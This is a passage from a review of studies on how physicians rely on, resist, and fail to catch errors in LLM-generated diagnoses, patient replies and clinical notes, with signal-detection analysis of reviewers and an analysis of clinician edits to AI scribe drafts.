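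The trial is also poor evidence about the effect of training because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained comparison group. Wrong advice still influenced these physicians, though training may have helped them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added warnings and confidence signals alongside training.

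### Mistakes that physicians would have made anyway

A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a model may not have deferred to it, because both make mistakes on difficult cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to estimate how much of this agreement would have happened without any advice.

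Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a model from written cases chosen for their difficulty. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but physicians could see the suggestions only in consultations chosen at random. When the suggestions were hidden, a physician who made the same error as the assistant could not have been deferring to it.

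The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of those (57%). The suggestion was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where the assistant's output was hidden, and physicians made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%).

If physicians who saw the suggestion had made matching errors at the hidden group's rate of 40%, about 21 of their 29 matching errors would have occurred anyway, so the display might explain roughly eight. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study is too small to rule out either no deference or a great deal of it. The hidden group also isn't a perfect baseline for other kinds of advice, because the assistant's only input was the conversation, and a physician who asked about the wrong things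 could lead it to the same wrong diagnosis.

Overall, the physicians did better with the assistant's suggestions visible. The right diagnosis was among their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. But in the easiest quarter of cases, visible suggestions were associated with accuracy about 8 points lower. That analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because advice can add little where physicians are usually right already and can still lead them into errors. The three authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

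### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

To separate deference from sensible use of advice, researchers need to know what a physician thought before seeing the advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the 2026 study of medical advice with citations, recorded physicians' initial answers. Its participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps. They first chose an answer on their own. They then saw a model's answer with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their original answer. This produced 736 pairs of answers from before and after the advice.

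The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Average accuracy can rise even when physicians pick up new mistakes from the model, if they correct more of their own. The study therefore used two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, each limited to decisions in which either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at the start.

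Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that physicians adopted when their own first answer was wrong:

110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that physicians kept when the model was wrong:

31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, physicians would score 100% on both measures. A physician who always copied the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. According to the paper, these physicians did neither, so indiscriminate deference describes their behaviour badly. But they had already committed to the right answer in those 48 decisions, and they gave it up in 17. A clinician reviewing a draft usually hasn't written down an answer first, and so has less to check the draft against.

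The study's totals also make it possible to work out what happened when both were right or both were wrong:

| Before the physician saw the advice | Decisions | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, model wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

After seeing the advice, physicians were still wrong in 128 decisions. They had rejected correct advice in 61 of these, more than three times the 17 in which they had accepted wrong advice. The model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

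The study had no group that reconsidered each question without the model's advice, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking again. But the last row of the table shows that when the physicians' first answer and the model's were both wrong, the physicians never reached the right answer. These were probably the hardest questions, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that most of the gain came from the advice.

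Whether this is a good result depends on the physician's role. If the goal is the highest average score, these physicians trusted the model too little. If their job is to stop the model's errors from reaching a patient, they failed in about a third of the cases where they had known better. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, reliance and task performance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. The two scores here have that limitation because they weight every question equally, so a wrong answer about a harmless rash counts as much as one about a melanoma.

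### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

All the answers in the dermatology study came with citations. Physicians differed in whether they thought that at least one of the cited passages supported the answer, and their willingness to change their minds differed with it:

| Decision | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
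| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a citation supported it, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. No passage could have established a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug can look like evidence without containing the relevant fact.

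Citations are still a useful signal of whether the model is right. On questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found support for its answer and 65.8% when they didn't. Similarly, when a physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right, it was the model in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support for its answer. Giving way was usually the better choice, which is why the exceptions are so hard to catch.

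The counts for wrong advice are small. The 34.8% has a 95% confidence interval from 17.2% to 52.6%, and a single changed decision would move it by more than four points. A more serious problem is that support was not assigned at random. Physicians judged the passages themselves, after seeing the model's answer. They were told to set aside whether they thought the answer was right, but someone who already finds an answer convincing may well read the passage more generously and then switch. In that case the rating would be a result of persuasion, not its cause, and removing the citation might not change the physician's decision. The authors call for an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their topic.

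The conditions also discouraged checking. Participants were told not to consult textbooks or colleagues, and the expected time of 20 to 30 minutes left less than two minutes per question. The display hid the names of the sources and highlighted sentences relevant to the topic.

The model's writing style can't explain the result, because the researchers had told it to return only the letter of its chosen answer. The text physicians read came from published guidelines and a textbook. If the citations did persuade physicians, they did so by making the answer look supported by evidence. A fluent draft may also look well supported when it includes specific test results or words attributed to the patient, but this study didn't test that.

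### Explanations and their format

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did vary what the model wrote. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments in total. A case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologist typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without a model. The other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats:

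- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, about 63 words long on average
- a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of possible conditions, here five with a short justification for each (about 209 words)
- a chain of thought, which is a step-by-step account of the reasoning that leads to one diagnosis (about 189 words)

The chain of thought helped most. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

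The formats also differed in how often radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnosis. They did so in 30.4% of cases with a chain of thought, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They gave the list's top-ranked wrong diagnosis in 63.3% or 80.0% of cases.

The chain of thought did about as well as the bare diagnosis, which counts against a simple version of the fluency worry, that longer and better-argued text makes people accept more errors. Spitzer and colleagues think that visible reasoning gives radiologists something to check, while a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages them from thinking of a sixth.

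However, the comparison of wrong advice rests on few cases. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 was wrong in five when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list (judged by its top choice) and four when it gave a chain of thought. These weren't all the same cases, so the wrong answers on the list may just have been more believable. The hidden suggestions in the Spanish study also show that a radiologist can arrive at the model's wrong answer independently, so a matching error doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the model.

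Better advice also explains part of the gain in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out a chain of thought, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% when it gave a list. The chain of thought still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the benefit was no longer significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Because this check leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, it doesn't refute the main result, though it makes that result less certain.

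Another finding may matter more for clinicians who sign model-written text. When the chain of thought led to the correct diagnosis, radiologists agreed with it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 94.0% if it contained errors. Errors in the reasoning do no harm when people use only the diagnosis, but in a consultation letter the reasoning goes into the record along with the conclusion.

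### When physicians ignore or overrule the machine

Several studies suggest that physicians rely on AI too little, or at least don't follow it blindly. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians made so little use of the model's good advice. Proposed explanations include badly worded questions to the model and physicians' attachment to their first impressions.

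Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in real consultations with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and it wrote the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.57), and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

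The paper overstates the classifier result by calling it compelling evidence that physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's content. A classifier detects general shifts across many notes, and a handful of copied errors wouldn't cause one. The trial had no list of mistakes in the reports, so it can't show what physicians did when a report was wrong. Physicians also spent only about 15 seconds reading each report, which left little time for careful checking and perhaps not much for being influenced. Yet 63 of the 111 specialists named the preliminary diagnoses as one of the chatbot's most valuable features, so at least some of them thought the suggestions were affecting their work.

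Radiologists can also be more critical of a machine's reading than of a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader, who marked suspicious areas, was either another radiologist or an AI product. The marks looked alike, and the second readers learned who had made them in only a random half of the cases. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made them. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was (19.1% against 13.6%).

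Part of this may be because some of the AI's errors were easier to spot. It often marked harmless calcium deposits, and second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms over the larger deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. The readers had also seen a summary of how the AI performs and where it tends to fail. Most clinicians who use an AI scribe have probably never seen such a summary for their own product.

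The second readers' scepticism didn't improve the final decisions. Accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could clear. They also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. Across both types of first reader, they were better at rejecting wrong marks than at noticing missing ones, overruling 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but finding the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings (38%) where the first reader had missed it.

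Physicians may resist wrong advice in some studies and follow it in others because some advice is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily test a mark on an image by looking at the spot, whereas testing a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez treats the idea as a hypothesis, and the mammography benchmark fits it only partly, since those radiologists could see the image and still followed the wrong rating. Visit notes don't fit it neatly either, because any one fact is easy to check against the transcript, but nothing on the screen marks the wrong one.

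## How many planted errors physicians catch

A miss rate is the number of errors a reviewer overlooks divided by the number present, so someone other than the reviewer has to know how many there are. To get that count, researchers either plant errors in text they have already checked or ask other people to find the errors already there, as *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* did for dictated notes before and after sign-off.

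Realistic errors are hard to plant, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Their checking models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Clinicians may also consider a planted error less serious than the researchers intended. *RadMatch* (2026), a study of radiology reports, used planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. Some errors counted as missed in such studies may therefore be ones that the reviewer saw and let pass.

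### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

A reviewer who flagged every draft would miss no flawed ones, but the flags would be useless for telling flawed drafts from sound ones. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, therefore uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer doesn't flag. The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer flags.

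The theory assumes that every draft arouses some amount of suspicion, and that flawed drafts arouse more on average. The reviewer flags a draft when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound drafts, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is zero when the reviewer leans neither way, negative when they flag readily and positive when they are reluctant to flag:

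d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Suppose that two reviewers each read 100 flawed and 100 sound drafts (the figures are invented):

| Reviewer | Flawed drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
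| Perceptive | 70 | 10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Perceptive, but as ready to flag as the cautious reviewer | 85 | 22 | 1.81 | −0.14 |

The first two reviewers reach the same hit rate, the cautious one by flagging anything doubtful and the perceptive one by telling flawed drafts from sound ones. If the perceptive reviewer flagged drafts as readily as the cautious one, they would catch 15 more errors without getting any better at recognising them.

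Published results can mislead in the same way. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested models and two doctors on clinical texts that each contained one planted error or none. Its results imply that o1-preview, an OpenAI model, flagged about 95% of the flawed texts, more than either doctor, but also about 62% of the sound ones. The model's overall accuracy was 67%, compared with 80% and 72% for the doctors.

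Physicians sometimes miss errors because they don't recognize them, not because they are reluctant to flag them. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists 100 reports containing 64 planted errors. One senior radiologist and one trainee each raised two false alarms, but the senior radiologist found 60 of the errors and the trainee found 26. The trainee was less able to recognize errors, and a lower threshold for flagging would not have closed that gap on its own.

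### Flawed replies to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises the best-known planted-error study of model-written drafts, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with a model-written draft reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained planted errors, and the researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed them.

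Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two contained dangerous omissions. One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

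Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error. Only five caught the missed ketoacidosis, and only one fixed all four drafts. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the errors.

Physicians who edited a draft did not always catch its error. According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the flawed drafts unchanged. Since 13 to 15 people missed each error, between four and eight edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

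Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the model's performance, and 75% (15 physicians) agreed that the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient an uncorrected error.

With only 20 physicians, the miss rates are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) gives:

13 of 20 missed = 65% (43% to 82%)

15 of 20 missed = 75% (53% to 89%)

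The intervals overlap too much to rank the four errors by difficulty. They also cover only the uncertainty from the choice of physicians. Four errors are a very small sample of what a model can get wrong, and four others might have produced a quite different average. Still, even at the lower ends of these intervals, around half of physicians would miss errors like these.

The simulation can't show why physicians missed the errors, because it had no group writing replies without a draft. Some physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own, much as the Spanish family doctors often made the assistant's mistakes without seeing its suggestions. That explanation is less plausible for the outdated vaccine advice and hardly plausible for the misspelling, which a physician would be unlikely to type independently.

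The study also had no clumsily written version of the same errors, so it measures missed errors but can't separate the effect of smooth prose from that of trust, haste or a plausible first answer. Medical Economics lists automation bias, confirmation bias, burnout and a failure to consider other diagnoses as possible causes, but not polished wording. The result is compatible with all four listed causes.

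### Other texts and other kinds of error

Reviewers in other planted-error studies caught more. Pooled counts for all 12 radiologists in the study by Shen and colleagues give a miss rate of about 35%, with individual rates from 6% to 64%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reviews an earlier test by Gertz and colleagues, in which senior radiologists missed about 11% of the errors in 200 radiology reports and less senior ones missed 20%. The radiologists in *RadMatch* logged an average of 4.2 errors in reports with five to seven planted ones. If everything they logged was a planted error, they missed between 16% and 40%. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of sound reports.

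In *CARE* (2026), by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions from summaries when they had the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues, who cite this figure, regard even it as optimistic. Reviewers may have a lot to compare for a hospital stay. In one set of discharge summaries that *CARE* uses, the source for each admission averaged 24.5 notes and about 358 sentences.

The table compares miss rates by kind of error. The rates for radiology reports are pooled across all 12 readers. The two ends of each range from Ben Abacha and colleagues are the rates for their two doctors.

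| Kind of error | Study | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug treatment | Ben Abacha and colleagues | 18–20% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Ben Abacha and colleagues | 17–28% |
| Wrong next step in care | Ben Abacha and colleagues | 17–31% |
| Wrong organism named as the cause | Ben Abacha and colleagues | 27–57% |
| Left and right confused | Shen and colleagues | 27% |
| Spelling error | Shen and colleagues | 35% |
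| Wrong word inserted or substituted | Shen and colleagues | 38% |
| Words or findings left out of a radiology report | Shen and colleagues | 38% |
| Omission from a summary | *CARE* | about 50% |
| Misspelt medicine in a reply to a patient | Biro and colleagues | 65–75% |
| Missed emergency in a reply to a patient | Biro and colleagues | 65–75% |

Spelling errors appear twice in the table, and the primary care physicians missed theirs about twice as often as the radiologists did. This comparison is weak evidence, because the primary care physicians were tested on one misspelled medicine name, while the spelling errors in the radiologists' reports mostly confused Chinese characters that sound alike. But the same gap appears in the rest of the table, and the difference in tasks probably explains much of it. The radiologists were looking for errors and spent two to three minutes on each report.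 The primary care physicians were answering messages and got credit for catching an error only if they corrected it. By contrast, the two doctors in the *MEDEC* study got credit for flagging a text even if they blamed the wrong sentence.

The difference between detecting an error and locating it can be large. On real hospital notes, one of the doctors correctly judged whether there was an error in 76% of the texts but identified the faulty sentence, or correctly said there was none, in only 42%. In about a third of the notes, the doctor sensed a problem but flagged a correct sentence. In practice, this reviewer might have changed that sentence and signed the note with the real error still in it.

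*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, argues that omissions ought to be the hardest errors to catch. The counts support this only weakly. Radiologists missed omissions about as often as inserted words, and Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions and other errors at roughly the same rate. However, neither study planted the kind of omission that worries people about visit notes, such as a missing allergy that leaves no clue in the note. An omission in a radiology report often leaves a visible contradiction, such as a description of inflamed sinuses followed by the conclusion "normal study", and in Biro's simulation the patient's message itself contained the symptoms.

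A partial omission may be even harder to catch. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place, so a fact can be missing from the section where a colleague would look for it but still be mentioned in passing elsewhere. They found no published figure for how often people catch partial omissions.

Naturally occurring errors don't seem to be much easier or harder to find than planted ones, at least in radiology. Shen and colleagues also tested readers on 50 reports from two other hospitals that had failed quality control, mixed with 50 that had passed. A mid-career radiologist missed 28% of the 60 errors and a trainee missed 38%. When the errors were planted, other mid-career radiologists had missed 30% to 34% and other trainees had missed 47% to 64%.

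### Errors in a language the physician can't read

Machine translation is an unusual test because physicians who can't read the output can't be swayed by its style. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese to review 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. The errors were Google Translate's own rather than planted, and three bilingual physicians had judged each translation and agreed on how much harm it could do.

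All participants first decided without help. Then one group saw an automatic quality label, such as "retains most of the meaning", and the other saw a back-translation, which is the same system's translation of the Chinese text back into English. The translation of an instruction to start two antibiotics posed a high clinical risk, and 94% of physicians who saw the back-translation correctly held it back, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a sentence saying that surgeons had drained the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%.

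The labels help explain these misses. Nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk, and seven of those nine were labeled as keeping all or most of the meaning. Physicians who handed over those seven were trusting a wrong machine-generated label, much as the radiologists trusted the wrong mammogram ratings.

When the researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, the back-translation group did better on bad translations but worse on good ones, and the label group did better overall. The back-translation may have lowered physicians' threshold for holding a translation back more than it improved their ability to tell good translations from bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a patient is worse off with no written instructions or with wrong ones.

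### When errors are rare

Errors were common in all of these experiments, appearing in about half the texts in the studies by Shen and colleagues and Ben Abacha and colleagues, and in four of the 18 in Biro's. In practice, minor errors may be just as common, but dangerous ones are rarer. In the Davis pilot, physicians found potentially serious errors in about one note in 20.

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. People looking for weapons in images of luggage, or for tumours in scans, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Much of the effect seems to come from a higher threshold for reporting a target, since searchers who rarely find one also raise fewer false alarms.

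This change can be perfectly rational. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should set the threshold at

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(sound drafts ÷ flawed drafts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

The rarer flawed drafts are, the higher this threshold. For the perceptive reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.81, the formula gives:

| Drafts that are flawed | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
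|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | the same | 82% | 18% |
| 5% | the same | 23% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10 times | 99% | 64% |
| 5% | 10 times | 71% | 10% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling flawed drafts from sound ones in every row. If a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the miss rate still rises from about 1% to 29% when the share of flawed drafts falls from half to one in 20. A test in which half the texts are flawed could therefore make reviewers look far more reliable than they would be at work.

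Checking is also less rewarding when errors are rare. In the last row, 1,000 drafts would include 50 flawed ones. The reviewer would flag about 35 of those and about 99 sound ones, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong. Automated proofreaders have the same problem, as *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) points out. When Shen and colleagues moved their model from the test reports to 800 reports from routine practice, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 92% to 57%. A busy physician who keeps opening the transcript and finding the draft correct may reasonably start opening it less often.

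Biro and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their simulation, where the many sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a gradual loss of attention, as quoted in Medical Economics. The simulation doesn't test this idea, because every physician saw the same four flawed drafts among 18. A loss of attention would also differ from a higher threshold, because an inattentive reviewer becomes worse at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, while a reviewer with a higher threshold can still tell them apart but needs more evidence before acting. A warning that errors are common might be enough to help the reviewer with the higher threshold, but the inattentive one would have to read the drafts more attentively.

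Reading a draft differs from scanning luggage, and physicians at work have some advantages over those in a simulation, since they may know the patient and a real person will act on the reply. To find out how much the rarity of errors matters, researchers would have to give clinicians the same planted errors in two sets of drafts, one where half the drafts are flawed and one where very few are, and count both misses and false alarms.

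## What editing removes and what it leaves

Everyday drafts contain no planted errors, so researchers usually measure only how much the clinician changed before signing. A randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department was more informative because the researchers followed individual errors from the draft into the final document. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

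The researchers randomised 153 children who were going home from the department. In one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from templates as usual. In the other, a model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts for clinicians to edit. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with model drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those 58 drafts (83%), and what they fixed depended heavily on the kind of error:

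| Error in the draft | Number present | Number fixed | Share fixed (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

The Wilson intervals don't overlap, although they should be wider if a few clinicians or documents account for many of the errors. 20 of the 44 errors survived. Only ten drafts went through unedited, so unless those held several errors each, many of the surviving errors were in documents that a clinician had edited.

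Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records were model-drafted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5%. Physicians in the Davis pilot found potentially serious errors in about 5% of drafts before correcting them, so the trial can't show that review removed errors of that kind.

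Families in both groups understood the documents about equally well (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). The study measured whether a family's understanding agreed with the record. If "the record" means the signed document, a family that accurately remembered a wrong entry would have scored well.

### Why additions stand out and substitutions don't

The same model made both kinds of error in the same documents, presumably in equally smooth prose, yet clinicians fixed one kind three times as often as the other. Fluency alone can't explain that difference, so the errors must also differ in how easily a reader can notice them.

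A clinician who has just seen a child will probably remember if they didn't do an examination that the draft describes. Deleting a sentence is also easy because the clinician doesn't have to look up a replacement. Clinicians may have cut some unsupported additions just to shorten the document, without deciding that the statements were false.

A wrong expansion of an abbreviation, like other plausible substitutions, doesn't look out of place. Suppose a chart says a child was "treated for OM last month". OM can mean otitis media, an ear infection, or osteomyelitis, a bone infection. A careful reader might stop to ask which one the author meant, but once the model has written out "osteomyelitis", the clinician can't see the ambiguity without going back to the chart.

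Here the prose may contribute to the problem after all. Expanding shorthand makes a document easier to read, but it also creates the error and hides the reason to check for it.

Clinicians may also have noticed some of these errors and left them in because they seemed harmless, as in the planted-error studies. That would fit with the absence of discrepancies with serious consequences.

The Korean study *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a little supporting evidence on additions. Six emergency physicians edited drafts for the same 50 cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed this, and the least experienced one left it in. That proportion is close to the 82% in the paediatric trial, but it concerns a single error.

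### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure of safety

Guo and colleagues' review of portal messaging lists edit distance and message length among the common measures of how clinicians use drafted replies. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is probably popular because software can calculate it from the draft and the signed text without anyone reading either.

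What it leaves out becomes clear when each statement in a draft is sorted by whether it was right and whether the clinician changed it:

| | Draft was right | Draft was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician left it alone | No error | Residual error |
| Clinician changed it | Harmless rewording, or a new error | Correction, or a different error |

Edit distance reflects only the bottom row, and it can't tell the two columns apart. The number that matters for the patient is

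errors left = errors in the draft − errors corrected + errors the clinician introduced

and none of the terms on the right is an edit count. For the two kinds of error in the paediatric trial, the first two terms give 44 − 24 = 20, before counting any mistakes that clinicians added themselves.

Researchers need the source record, the draft and the signed text to fill in this equation. Comparing unedited drafts with final records, as Yesil recommends hospitals do to find persistent errors, isn't enough. If both contain "osteomyelitis", hospitals can tell that nobody changed the word, but not whether it was wrong. Comparing the source record with the signed text reveals the error, but not whether the model or the clinician made it.

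A clinician may add an examination finding to a visit note that is missing from the transcript because nobody said it aloud. Comparing the note with the transcript alone would count this correct addition as a fabrication. A fair comparison therefore also needs the chart, and sometimes the clinician's own account.

Much editing also has little to do with safety. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long physicians' edits took. Messages involving clinical interpretation took the longest to edit individually, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. Giving the model access to the appointment calendar could greatly reduce a clinic's total editing without making its patients any safer from bad clinical advice.

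Less editing can mean that drafts contain fewer errors or that their errors are harder to see. In Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, six clinicians rated how much editing they thought each reply to 51 patient messages would need, on a four-point scale where lower means less. Replies drafted by the tool from Epic, a large vendor of record systems, averaged 2.38. Replies from two newer systems that the hospital managed itself averaged 1.46 and 1.41. Either explanation could account for the lower ratings, and the researchers say that they did not establish clinical safety.

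### What clinicians changed in 200 visit notes

The most detailed description of real edits comes from the University of California, Irvine, where 73 clinicians in 33 specialties used two commercial scribes. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits between September 2024 and August 2025. Software found 1,804 changes, made up of 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The researchers grouped these into 713 edits, each covering the smallest run of sentences that contained the change, and labelled what each edit affected:

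| What the edit affected | Edits | Share of 713 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 285 | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 216 | 30.3% |
| Medication | 195 | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 185 | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 135 | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 127 | 17.8% |
| Name, age or other identifying details | 63 | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical wording | 51 | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 32 | 4.5% |
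| Degree of certainty | 29 | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 22 | 3.1% |

The shares are percentages of edits, not notes, and they add up to more than 100% because one edit can affect several things. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

These clinicians corrected facts as well as wording. They changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, corrected which side of the body a problem was on, and turned "Keppra one pump BID" into "Keppra 500 mg BID" (an epilepsy drug, taken twice a day). Some also restored uncertainty that had been lost, for example changing "due to" to "likely due to". In one note, a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, became a suspected drug eruption after a negative blood test.

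Other edits change no facts. One clinician replaced "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name of the same antidepressant. Edit distance counts this as one replaced word, the same as a change to a different drug.

Guo and colleagues didn't check the drafts or the final notes for correctness, so the table doesn't show that orders were the scribes' worst errors or that certainty was hardly a problem. Certainty might account for only 4.1% of edits because the drafts seldom overstated things, or because clinicians seldom noticed when they did. The figure for abbreviations is even less useful for judging how often the scribes expanded abbreviations wrongly, since in several of the examples clinicians introduced the abbreviation, as when they shortened "right arm" to "R arm".

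The labels are somewhat uncertain, because the eight people who applied them reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One clinician changed "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc", which the researchers describe as replacing lay language with medical terminology, but which also looks like a change to the finding.

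Clinicians often condensed the drafts too. They turned long paragraphs into lists, moved details to other sections and shortened or removed social information, such as accounts of a patient's transport needs. A shorter note is easier for the next clinician to use, but if that patient later misses appointments because they can't get to the clinic, the clinician who deleted the information will have introduced an omission.

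### Replies that stay close to the draft

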